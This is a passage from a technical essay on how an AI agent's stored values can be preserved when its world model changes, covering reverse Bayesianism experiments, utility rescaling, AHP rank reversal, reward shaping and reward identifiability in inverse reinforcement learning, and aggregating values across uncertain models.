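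Defenders of the rule could reply that the filmgoer should have expected an easy film all along and is only correcting a careless inference. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer couldn't have made the inference without the idea of language difficulty. Defenders could also divide the change into two steps, in which the filmgoer first becomes aware of the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial, because nothing that would count as learning happens to the filmgoer between the steps. The two-step account is consistent, but it makes the rule much less useful, since the agent could end up with any ratios at all.

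They accept that the rule may hold in Karni and Vierø's own setting, where consequences are as specific as possible and new states exclude the old ones. The same restriction keeps values stable. An agent that prefers a gas heater to an electric one may reverse its preference after learning about carbon monoxide. This reversal is a change in beliefs about what a gas heater leads to if consequences are fully specific, but a change in the stored values if outcomes are as coarse as "a warm room".

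### A laboratory test

People seem to keep the old ratios, on average, in simple cases. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) gave 344 participants an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each. The participants didn't know these numbers. They watched 20 draws, estimated the probability of each prize, and named the lowest price they would accept for the right to a draw. The experimenters then brought out a hidden urn of 15 balls, each worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others, and emptied it into the first. The participants gave new estimates and prices.

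At the start, the experimenters told some participants that the urn contained exactly two prizes and others that new balls might be added. They used both versions because promising people a fixed urn and then paying them from a changed one would have deceived them.

The average estimate for each old prize fell by 7.5 to 13.6 percentage points in every group. The ratio between the two estimates did not change significantly in three of the four groups. In the fourth, whose members had been forewarned and then saw the high prize, the ratio moved one way for 61 people and the other way for 29, but mostly by very little. In all four groups, a Bayesian test favoured no average change in the ratio, by factors of 6.6 to 16.4.

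Only about a fifth of the participants kept their ratio exactly the same. The others' shifts mostly cancelled out, so the result describes the average participant better than it describes any individual.

In a second experiment, 174 people drew marbles from virtual urns, where any draw could reveal a new colour, and revised their estimates after each draw. With a correction for multiple testing, none of nine tests showed a significant change in the ratios. But many participants kept their old estimates, perhaps because the screen had a button that filled them in again.

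People who aren't paying attention would also be expected to show no change. Becker (2023) registered a follow-up, *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, to address this problem. The 241 participants made 40 draws from each of three urns, knowing that the contents might change after a certain point. The team's published article, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports that participants kept the old ratios when the new world contained parts of the old one, but eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one when the whole system might have changed.

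These experiments test beliefs, not values. The prizes were money, which participants already knew how to value, so nobody had to decide how good an unfamiliar outcome was. Participants did adjust their selling prices sensibly when new balls appeared. Among those who had not been warned, the average price fell from 110 tokens to 86 after the low prize appeared and rose from 110 to 154 after the high one.

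### Valuing what one cannot yet describe

An agent may suspect that its list of outcomes is incomplete before it discovers what is missing. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) models such an agent by adding a placeholder to the list, meaning roughly "something I can't describe", and giving it a utility. The placeholder stands for consequences that the agent can't yet imagine and that may not exist.

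Suppose the temperature agent, with utilities of 0 for "far too hot", 0.6 for "slightly warm" and 1 for "on target", considers a new type of heater that it expects to hit the target with probability 0.9 and to do something indescribable with probability 0.1. If the agent thinks this heater is exactly as good as a certain outcome worth 0.8, the placeholder's utility x must satisfy

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × x = 0.8,

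which gives x = −1. This agent fears the unknown more than it fears an overheated room. One that valued the heater at 0.98 would have a placeholder utility of 0.8 and much less fear.

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends this approach to decisions over long periods, during which an agent may make many discoveries.

Becker and colleagues found signs that participants felt hope rather than fear about new outcomes. Before the new balls appeared, forewarned participants asked for 135 to 138 tokens to sell a draw, compared with about 110 among the others. This may overstate their optimism, because people tend to ask for more when they sell something uncertain. And 182 of the 193 forewarned participants had assigned no probability to a prize they hadn't seen.

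A ranking could include the placeholder too, but the agent couldn't average it with other outcomes, so it couldn't decide about the heater. In any format, the placeholder's value is a temporary guess. Once the agent learns what the heater does, it needs a value for that outcome, which may be far from −1.

### What it takes to place a newcomer

To value a new outcome, the agent needs a judgement that its stored values don't contain, which could come from its designers, for example. The kind of judgement it needs depends on whether those values are stored as rankings, ratios or utilities.

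An agent adds a new outcome to a ranking by finding its position among the old ones. If each comparison halves the remaining positions, about ten comparisons are enough to place it among a thousand outcomes. In a ratio representation, the agent needs one ratio between the new outcome and any old outcome whose value isn't zero, and the other ratios follow by multiplication.

Cardinal utility needs one lottery comparison. Suppose the temperature agent discovers an outcome N that is better than "on target". The designers look for the probability p at which "on target" for certain is exactly as good as N with probability p and "far too hot" otherwise. Since "far too hot" is worth 0,

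1 = p · u(N), so u(N) = 1/p.

If p is 0.25, N is worth 4. If N is worse than "far too hot", they instead look for the p that makes "far too hot" exactly as good as a gamble that gives "on target" with probability p and N otherwise. Then u(N) = −p/(1 − p), so if p is 0.8, N is worth −4.

A slot in the ranking is easier to find than a utility, but it leaves more choices undecided. Suppose the agent can have a slightly warm room (worth 0.6) for certain, or take a 10% chance of N and a 90% chance of a room that is far too hot (worth 0). It should take the chance only if N is worth more than 6, and it can't tell whether N is worth that much just from knowing that N is at the top of the ranking. A slot in the middle is more informative, since an outcome between "slightly warm" and "on target" must be worth between 0.6 and 1.

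But ratios and utilities may be less precise than they look. If the designers can't decide between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, N could be worth 100 or 50. Ratios are no easier to judge, as QURI's test of relative value functions showed. An agent that stores utilities can allow for this by treating N's slot in the ranking as a range of possible utilities until it has a better estimate. It then has at least as much information as an agent with only a ranking.

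### Rescaling to a fixed range

A new outcome can also disrupt values that the agent had already settled. Some systems keep their utilities between 0 and 1 by applying

u′ = (u − worst) / (best − worst).

When the temperature agent discovers the outcome worth 4, its utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 become 0, 0.15 and 0.25, and the new outcome gets 1. This is a positive affine transformation, so the agent's choices between lotteries don't change. But if the agent also follows the rule "accept anything above 0.5", it will now reject a slightly warm room and a room on target, both of which it used to accept.

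Discovering a terrible outcome has the opposite effect. If the new outcome is worth −4, its value becomes 0 and the old outcomes' values become 0.8, 0.92 and 1, so the agent now accepts a room that is far too hot.

Fixed costs cause the same problem. Suppose the agent subtracts 0.2 for burning extra fuel. Bringing the room from slightly warm to on target gains 0.4, so it's worth the fuel. After the agent discovers the outcome worth 4, the same change gains only 0.1, so the agent leaves the room as it is, even though neither the fuel nor the room has changed.

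The simplest solution is to keep the old zero and unit, and let the new outcome be worth 4 or −4. Another is to define the rule by an outcome instead of a number. "Accept anything at least as good as slightly warm" works with a ranking, ratios or utilities, and no discovery changes which old outcomes it accepts. But "Accept the best two outcomes" depends on position in the ranking, so it stops accepting "slightly warm" as soon as a better outcome is discovered.

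Probabilities must add up to 1, so they shrink when new states appear. Utilities don't have to add up to anything, so rescaling them introduces an avoidable weakness. People may still want a common range for other reasons, such as comparing the utilities of rival models.

### Rank reversal

When options are judged on several criteria, normalising can even reverse the order of old options. The best-known case comes from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision-making method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. People judge how many times better one option is than another on each criterion. The method turns these ratios into scores that add up to 1 for each criterion, then averages the scores across the criteria.

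*On a Short-Coming of Saaty's Method of Analytic Hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) compares three options on three equally important criteria. The ratios A:B:C are 1:9:1 on the first criterion, 9:1:1 on the second and 8:9:1 on the third. B ranks first. The paper then adds an exact copy of B.

| Option | Scores with three options | Average | Scores after adding the copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
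| A | 1/11, 9/11, 8/18 | 0.45 | 1/20, 9/12, 8/27 | 0.37 |
| B | 9/11, 1/11, 9/18 | 0.47 | 9/20, 1/12, 9/27 | 0.29 |
| C | 1/11, 1/11, 1/18 | 0.08 | 1/20, 1/12, 1/27 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | | | 9/20, 1/12, 9/27 | 0.29 |

A now leads, although every ratio between the original options is unchanged. In effect, adding the copy makes B's best criterion, the first, less important. The copy scores well on that criterion, so it raises the total there from 11 to 20 and shrinks B's lead over A from 8/11 to 8/20. It scores badly on the second criterion, so the total there rises only from 11 to 12 and A's lead over B shrinks only to 8/12.

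Saaty and Luis Vargas defended the result in *The Legitimacy of Rank Reversal* (1984), arguing that copies can legitimately affect a choice because an option may be worth less when it's no longer unique. Saaty later illustrated this with a shopper who likes two hats equally, then learns the shop has a second copy of one. She buys the other because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat.

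The shopper is being reasonable, but she values having an unusual hat, which the method doesn't take into account. It would penalise B just as much if nobody cared about uniqueness. An agent that values uniqueness can include it in its description of the outcomes. Also, when an agent's world model improves, a second entry may reflect only a finer distinction in the model, not more of anything in the world.

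Belton and Gear proposed giving the best option on each criterion a score of 1 instead of making the scores add up to 1. The averages are then 0.70 for B and 0.67 for A, and adding a copy of B changes neither. But a new option that beats all the existing ones on some criterion can still reverse their ranking. Suppose option D is three times as good as B on the first criterion and as bad as C on the others. B's score on the first criterion falls from 1 to 1/3, and A now ranks above B, with an average of 0.64 to B's 0.48.

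Critics including Jonathan Barzilai and F. A. Lootsma favoured multiplying scores across criteria instead of adding them. The overall ratio of A to B is then

(1/9 × 9/1 × 8/9)^(1/3) = (8/9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.96.

Any normalising total would appear in both A's score and B's, so it cancels when the two are compared. B therefore stays about 4% ahead whatever new outcomes are added.

Multiplication achieves this by changing the trade-offs between criteria. An option that scores 1 and 9 beats one that scores 4 and 4 when we add the scores (10 to 8), but loses when we multiply them (9 to 16). Someone who wants to add can avoid reversals by fixing the units instead. If a point is worth the same on every criterion, A gets 1 + 9 + 8 = 18 and B gets 9 + 1 + 9 = 19, whatever other options are on the list. The ratios within each criterion don't determine these units, because multiplying every option's score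 on one criterion by ten leaves its ratios unchanged. An agent that stores values as separate ratios for each criterion must therefore also store how the criteria compare.

### Near-duplicates in preference learning

A similar problem affects systems that learn values from comparisons. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They fit a score to each answer, usually with the Bradley–Terry model.

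Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and B to C, while 30% prefer B to C and C to A. If people compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by their average win rates. A wins 70% of the time against both B and C. B wins 30% of the time against A and always against C, for an average of 65%, so A ranks first. If we add an exact copy of C, A's average stays at 70%, but B always beats the copy too, so its average rises to (30 + 100 + 100)/3, or about 77%. B now ranks first, even though nobody's preferences among A, B and C have changed.

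Collecting more comparisons in the same way wouldn't prevent the reversal, because it depends on how many versions of each option are in the data. The reversal also requires people to disagree. If everyone's choices followed one Bradley–Terry model, adding the copy wouldn't change the other options' scores.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that the standard fitting method has this weakness. They require that adding near-duplicate answers barely change the scores a system learns. Their solution gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the data. In the example, counting each version of C as half an option lowers B's average back to 65% and returns A to first place.

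This solution needs a measure of how similar two options are, and that measure may be in doubt after an ontology shift. Two gases that were interchangeable in the old model may turn out to be oxygen and chlorine. An agent that still treated them as near-duplicates would give too little weight to the comparisons that distinguish them.

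## When the dynamics change but the outcomes do not

A change in dynamics, such as when the thermostat learns that its heater is slow, affects only how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. The list of outcomes stays the same, so the agent needs no translation map, and we might expect it to keep its values.

The agent's values are preserved if it stores a utility for every complete trajectory. The agent keeps those utilities, recalculates the probability of each trajectory and chooses again. A ranking of trajectories also stays correct, but it may no longer be enough to choose an action once results become uncertain. Suppose a heater's boost setting always reached the target temperature, and the agent learns that it now leaves the room far too hot 30% of the time. The ranking of temperatures no longer determines whether boost is better than a gentle setting that always leaves the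 room slightly too warm.

Most artificial agents can't store a number for every trajectory, because there are too many. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead has a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for each step from a state s to a next state s′ by an action a. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, with each one discounted by a further factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1:

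G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour under one set of dynamics, but only some of them do so under every other set.

### Potential shaping

Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It can go straight to its dock, where its task ends, or first go through a workshop and do a job that gives a reward of 10. There are no other rewards, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The route through the workshop has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the direct route has a return of 0.

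Now give each state a number Φ, called its potential, and change every reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. The potential of a final state has to be zero, so we give the dock a potential of 0, the hall 2 and the workshop 5.

| Step | Original reward | Amount added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to workshop | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Workshop to dock | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
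| Hall to dock | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |

The route through the workshop now has a return of 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7, and the direct route has −2. Both have fallen by 2, the hall's potential, so the difference between them is still 9. The workshop's potential cancels out because the robot gains 0.9 × 5 when it enters and loses 5 one step later, which is discounted to 0.9 × 5. The potential of every state in the middle of a path cancels in this way, however long the path is.

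Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policies whatever the dynamics are. To see why, let Q(s, a) be the highest return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so the best action is still the best. This argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

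They also proved the converse: adding any function of the step that does not have this form will, for some dynamics and some original rewards, make the agent's new optimal policy worse by the old standard. So apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change of this type that is safe when nothing is known about the dynamics.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, an example cited in Klassen's (2016) lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the extra reward had come from a potential, the agent would have lost as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding towards it.

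Shaping step-by-step rewards is like adding a constant to utilities. It shifts the returns of all trajectories from a given starting state by the same amount, so it changes the ratios between returns but no comparison between those trajectories. The robot's two routes were worth 9 and 0 before shaping and 7 and −2 after it, so an agent that stored ratios would also have to store the zero point they were measured from.

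### What comparisons reveal about rewards

Designers often can't write down a reward function, so systems learn one from data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much each kind of data could reveal about the true reward function if there were an unlimited amount of it. It does this by working out which changes to the function would leave the data unchanged.

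Some of their results concern whole trajectories, which begin in one of the task's starting states. Others concern fragments, which can begin anywhere and have as few as zero steps.

| Data | Changes to the rewards that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
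| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same shaping, and multiplying every reward by a positive number |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the changes in the row above, and in some environments more |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Multiplying every reward by a positive number, and in some environments any change that keeps the rewards in order and leaves zero at zero |

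None of these data reveal anything about steps that cannot happen, and data on whole trajectories also reveal nothing about steps the agent cannot reach from a starting state.

The first four rows correspond to kinds of record familiar from measurement theory. Exact returns fix both the zero and the unit. Noisy comparisons fix the unit but not the zero, preferences between lotteries fix neither (as with any cardinal utility), and noiseless comparisons give only a ranking. The differences among the first three never affect a decision, because shaping and multiplication do not change the optimal policies, but the information missing from a ranking can affect one.

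Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones here because Skalse and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry noise. A learner can then find the reward of a single step by comparing it with a fragment of no steps, which has a return of zero. If people prefer the step with probability P, its reward is

R = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P)),

where β is larger for people who make fewer mistakes. People who never made mistakes would prefer any step with a positive reward to nothing every time, and comparing two such steps would show only which was better.

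Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that the learner could not infer the sizes of rewards from many other kinds of mistake. The learner also has to know β and see each comparison often enough to measure its frequency. An error in β is less serious, since it only multiplies all the rewards by the same number.

A noiseless ranking can also determine the relative sizes of rewards if it includes sequences of steps. In one of their examples, an agent has a single state and two actions with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once. A ranking that contains this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, which is 1.9 if γ is 0.9. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, comparisons between lotteries provide this kind of information.

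In another of their examples, the agent moves from one state to a second and then stays there forever with no reward. Every fragment that includes the first move is better than every fragment that doesn't, and there is nothing else to compare. The ranking would be the same whether the first move was worth 1 or a million. How much information a ranking of trajectories contains therefore depends on which trajectories the old dynamics made possible. If comparing those trajectories didn't show how large a reward was, the agent won't have that information when it needs it under the new dynamics.

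Noiseless comparisons aren't always enough to find an optimal policy in an environment that involves chance, even when the dynamics don't change, for the same reason that the ranking of temperatures wasn't enough to decide whether to use the boost setting. Most of the other kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues studied are enough as long as the environment stays the same.

### When the odds change

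Agents often store values for actions instead of trajectories. Each value is an average over the states the action might lead to, weighted by the old probabilities. The agent can't always remove those probabilities from the average.

Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in either case, and another gives 2 for reaching the first state and 0 for reaching the second. The average is 1 under both, so the agent's action values and behaviour are the same. If the probabilities change to 90% and 10%, the first reward function still gives an average of 1, but the second gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

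The discrepancy can be arbitrarily large. Any rewards r₁ and r₂ that add up to 2 have the same expected value as (1, 1) under the old odds. If the action is also worth 100 under the new odds, then 0.9r₁ + 0.1r₂ = 100, so r₁ = 124.75 and r₂ = −122.75.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Their result covers any true reward function, any old and new dynamics, and any list of numbers, one for each action in each state. A second reward function always exists that has the same average rewards as the true one under the old dynamics, but whose average rewards under the new dynamics equal the listed numbers wherever the two dynamics differ. The result applies to anything a learner could calculate from action values. That includes most of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function by watching someone act.

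A small change in dynamics has as bad a worst case as a large one. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a reward function and its opposite are at distance 1. If the dynamics change at all, even for one action in one state, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old data equally well have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment.

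His proof works by adding larger and larger multiples of a reward that averages zero under the old dynamics, until it outweighs the original reward. Knowing something about the size of the rewards makes this much less of a risk. If the odds change only from 50:50 to 51:49, making the action worth 100 takes rewards of 4,951 and −4,949. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, the action must be worth between 0.82 and 1.18 after that change, though after a change to 90:10 it could be worth anything from −6.2 to 8.2. Small changes in the dynamics are therefore dangerous mainly when nothing limits how large or strange the rewards can be.

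Even moderate rewards can cause trouble when the dynamics change a lot, as in Skalse's example of a grid whose edges wrap round. In the old environment the ground is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other three directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for every move with a rightward component and −1 for every move with a leftward one. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. (These numbers differ slightly from Skalse's so that the averages match exactly.) Under both functions, trying to go right is worth 1 on average and trying to go left is worth −1. If the ground dries out and the agent always moves straight, it will go right under the first function but left under the second.

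Comparing trajectories would have revealed the difference between these functions, because a trajectory shows where each step ended. Exact returns, noisy comparisons and preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories all determine the rewards, up to harmless changes, for every step the agent could reach under the old dynamics. If the new dynamics only change how likely those steps are, the agent can plan with the old rewards and lose nothing. But the old data don't determine the rewards for steps that only become possible under the new dynamics.

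Whether cardinal values survive a change in dynamics thus depends on whether they are assigned to trajectories or to actions. Ranking the actions instead of assigning them numbers doesn't help, because an agent that had stored only "right is better than left" for the slippery grid would have the same problem as one that had stored 1 and −1.

Shaping becomes harmful if the discount factor changes. This can happen when an agent revises its world model, since γ sometimes stands for the chance that a task will continue for another step. Suppose the designers shape the robot's rewards at γ = 0.9 with a potential of −100 for the workshop and 0 elsewhere. The robot loses 90 on entering the workshop and gains 100 on leaving it, which cancel after discounting (−90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0). If γ falls to 0.8, the sum is −90 + 0.8 × 100 = −10. The job in the workshop is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, but the route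 through it appears to be worth −2, so the robot goes straight to its dock. Skalse proves that the worst case is as bad as it is for a change in the dynamics, except in environments where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

### Learning from more than one environment

A change to a reward function is harmless over a range of possible dynamics only if it is harmless under each of them. Widening the range can therefore rule out changes that were harmless before, but it can't make any other changes harmless. Designers who know the dynamics, and know they are fixed, can use any reward function that makes the right actions optimal. If the dynamics could be anything, the only harmless changes are shaping and multiplication by a positive number, according to the theorem of Ng and colleagues.

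The same reasoning suggests a way to pin down a reward function, which is to watch someone pursue the same goal in several environments. In the example with two possible next states, suppose a learner could see that an action's average reward is 1 when the odds are 50:50 and 1.8 when they are 90:10. Then

0.5r₁ + 0.5r₂ = 1 and 0.9r₁ + 0.1r₂ = 1.8,

and the only solution is r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 0. With three possible next states the learner would need a third environment, and its odds could not be a blend of the first two.

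In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study rewards that depend on the current state and action but not on the next state. They assume that the person acts noisily, choosing better actions more often. Behaviour in one environment then leaves many reward functions possible, but behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the rewards up to an added constant. In a task that never ends, the constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, because adding it is equivalent to shaping with the same potential in every state. In a task that can end, adding a positive constant to the reward for every step would give the agent a reason to prolong the task.

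The requirement that the environments be "sufficiently different" matters because a second environment that differs only where all outcomes are equally good reveals very little. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the transition probabilities that can be checked with linear algebra. It also gives conditions under which a learner can find an optimal policy for a new environment without fully determining the reward function. The learner doesn't need to know which of the remaining reward functions is correct if the same actions are optimal under all of them there.

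Choosing what to observe helps a learner infer someone's reward function. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner pick the environments in which it watches someone behave optimally. If it can pick any environment, a small number removes all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. Some ambiguity always remains, because a reward function that gives the same reward to everything makes every behaviour optimal and so fits whatever the learner sees. If the learner can pick only from certain environments, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best it can do.

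*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers an agent that performs a series of tasks for someone. Whenever the agent acts in a way that person finds clearly wrong, it receives a demonstration of what it should have done. The aim is to keep the number of such mistakes low across all the tasks. An agent whose world model keeps changing is in a similar position, because each new set of dynamics can expose an error in its values that earlier ones hid.

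These methods still depend on a correct account of how people's behaviour relates to their values. Most assume that people discount the future by the same factor at every step, despite a good deal of evidence that they don't. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person who divides any cost or benefit t steps away by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise. Skalse and Abate show that such behaviour is not enough to identify the optimal policy, even in the environment where the learner observed it.

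An agent that expects its dynamics to change should therefore keep more information about its values than its present decisions require. It may now need to know only its best actions or their average values, but the rewards for individual steps can become useful again when the probabilities of outcomes change.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Shaping is safe under every set of dynamics only if the added terms depend on the transitions the agent actually makes, but they can become attached to its actions instead. Suppose the robot has two buttons in the hall, and the left one takes it to the workshop and the right one to the dock. Let each state's potential be the best return available from it: 9 for the hall and 10 for the workshop. After shaping, pressing left gets a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, pressing right gets −9, and leaving the workshop gets 0. These rewards are easy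 to learn from because the best action in each state gets 0 and any worse action gets less.

Now somebody swaps what the two buttons do. If the designers stored the reward of −9 for moving from the hall to the dock, the robot will press right, which now takes it to the workshop. If they stored it for pressing the right button, the robot will press left, go straight to the dock and miss the job. The second version recorded how to reach the goal under the old dynamics, along with the goal itself.

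In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed to prevent this by learning rewards that depend only on the current state. In the example, the reward would be 10 in the workshop and 0 elsewhere, and rewiring the buttons wouldn't affect it. They proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, then a learned state-only reward that produces optimal behaviour in one environment does so under all dynamics.

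The proof uses the fact that a shaping term includes the potential of the next state. A reward that depends only on the current state can contain such a term only if all the states that can follow the current one have the same potential. The theorem assumes that all the states are linked in a chain, where one state can lead to either A or B, another to either B or C, and so on. All the potentials must then be equal, so the learned reward differs from the true one by at most a constant.

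Their method, called AIRL, trains a classifier to tell an expert's steps from the agent's own, while the agent learns to fool it. The classifier's score for a step has the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the reward to keep and h absorbs any shaping. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, g matched the true reward when it could depend only on the state. When it could also depend on the action, it came out shaped.

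They then tested whether learned rewards would still work after the dynamics changed. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall in training and the right side in the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tests, a new agent learned from scratch using the reward that AIRL had inferred. The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better. The third row shows how a policy learned by imitation with another method, GAIL, scored when transferred.

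| What the agent carried over | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward on states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from the expert | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was nearly as good as the true one, while the reward that depended on both states and actions drew the agent towards the old path, which was now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl using its hind legs, but with the alternatives it didn't move forward at all. The ant trained on the state-only reward still scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward.

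Keeping actions out of the reward was not enough. Fu and colleagues also tried a method that evaluates whole trajectories, and even with rewards that depended only on the state, it scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant. It had trouble learning the original tasks, so it had little to transfer.

AIRL became a standard point of comparison, but later researchers struggled to get such good transfer from it, even after replacing its learning algorithm with a more efficient one. *oIRL* (2020) extended AIRL by dividing a task into several reusable behaviours, with a learned reward for each, and reported good transfer in more complex tasks.

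State-only rewards also have a drawback when the goal isn't only about states. On Half-Cheetah, a running task in which the dynamics stayed the same, the state-only version of Fu and colleagues' method scored 892, while the version that could also use actions scored 1,840. This is probably because the task penalises effort, which depends on the agent's actions. People also care about how things happen, not just where they end up, so someone may object to a lie even if it changes nothing else.

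In principle, one can always turn such a goal into one about states by adding the missing history to the state description. For example, "in the dock" becomes "in the dock, having come through the workshop". But as Skalse and colleagues point out, a learner may have no data about these extra states. If it can't observe them, using a state-only reward means assuming that the history doesn't matter.

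## When several world models remain possible

An agent often has to act before it knows which world model is right. Suppose it gives model 1 a probability of 0.6 and model 2 a probability of 0.4, and has a set of values for each. The models may describe outcomes in different terms, but the agent can still compare its actions, because each action has an expected utility on each model. If action X is worth 1 on model 1 and 0 on model 2, and action Y is worth the reverse, then X is worth 0.6 and Y is worth 0.4 when weighted by the models' probabilities, so the agent chooses X.

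If we double the utilities for model 2 alone, they still represent the same preferences within that model, but Y is now worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent chooses Y. Adding a constant to one model's utilities wouldn't change the choice, because it would raise the values of X and Y equally. The unit of a cardinal utility function made no difference when the agent had a single model, but now it determines what the agent does, as it did in the choice between helping two elephants and helping one human.

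Economists faced this problem when they tried to combine several people's preferences, and philosophers faced it when they asked what someone should do if unsure which moral theory is true. Most of the proposed solutions come from their work. To apply them here, we replace each person or moral theory with a world model and its values.

### Combining rankings

Storing only rankings might seem safer because they have no unit. The agent then has one ranking of its actions for each model and has to combine them, much as an election combines voters' rankings.

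An example in *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) shows how this can go wrong. A manager has to hire one of three applicants and is unsure which moral view is correct. He gives 30% probability to a view that ranks them A, B, C, 30% to one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% to one that ranks them C, A, B. If he compares two applicants at a time and picks the one more likely to be better, A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Whichever applicant he hires, this method favors another.

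The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this isn't a peculiarity of majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that one might expect a method of combining rankings to meet. With models in the place of voters, they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
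- Weak Pareto: if A is better than B on every model, A ranks above B in the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no model whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the other rankings are.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each model orders A and B.

When there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. Giving the models unequal weights doesn't help, because the theorem covers weighted methods too. If model 1 has probability 0.6 and model 2 has probability 0.4, weighted majority voting always follows model 1, so model 1 is a dictator.

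According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings don't contain enough information for satisfactory collective choices. In 1970 he extended Arrow's framework by replacing each ranking with a utility function. If the functions share a unit, the impossibility no longer holds. The agent can subtract Y's utility from X's on each model, multiply the difference by that model's probability, and add up the results. This method meets all five conditions, restated for utilities.

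Without a shared unit, an agent that stores cardinal utilities faces Arrow's theorem just as an agent with rankings does, unless it gives up one of the conditions. Independence lets the method use only the utilities of X and Y when it compares them. If each function's zero and unit are arbitrary, those two utilities show only which action is better, because rescaling the function can make the gap between them any size.

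### MacAskill's voting proposal

An agent can avoid combining its models by acting on the most probable one. MacAskill and colleagues reject this rule using the case of a judge who can convict a man she thinks innocent (A), call for a retrial (B) or acquit him and set off a deadly riot (C). She gives 35% probability to a view that ranks these A, B, C, 34% to one that ranks them B, C, A, and 31% to one that ranks them C, B, A. Under the rule she would convict him, although the other two views rank that last and all three rank a retrial first or second. The rule's result also depends on how finely the agent divides the views. Splitting a model with a probability of 40% into two versions with 20% each makes a rival with 30% the most probable.

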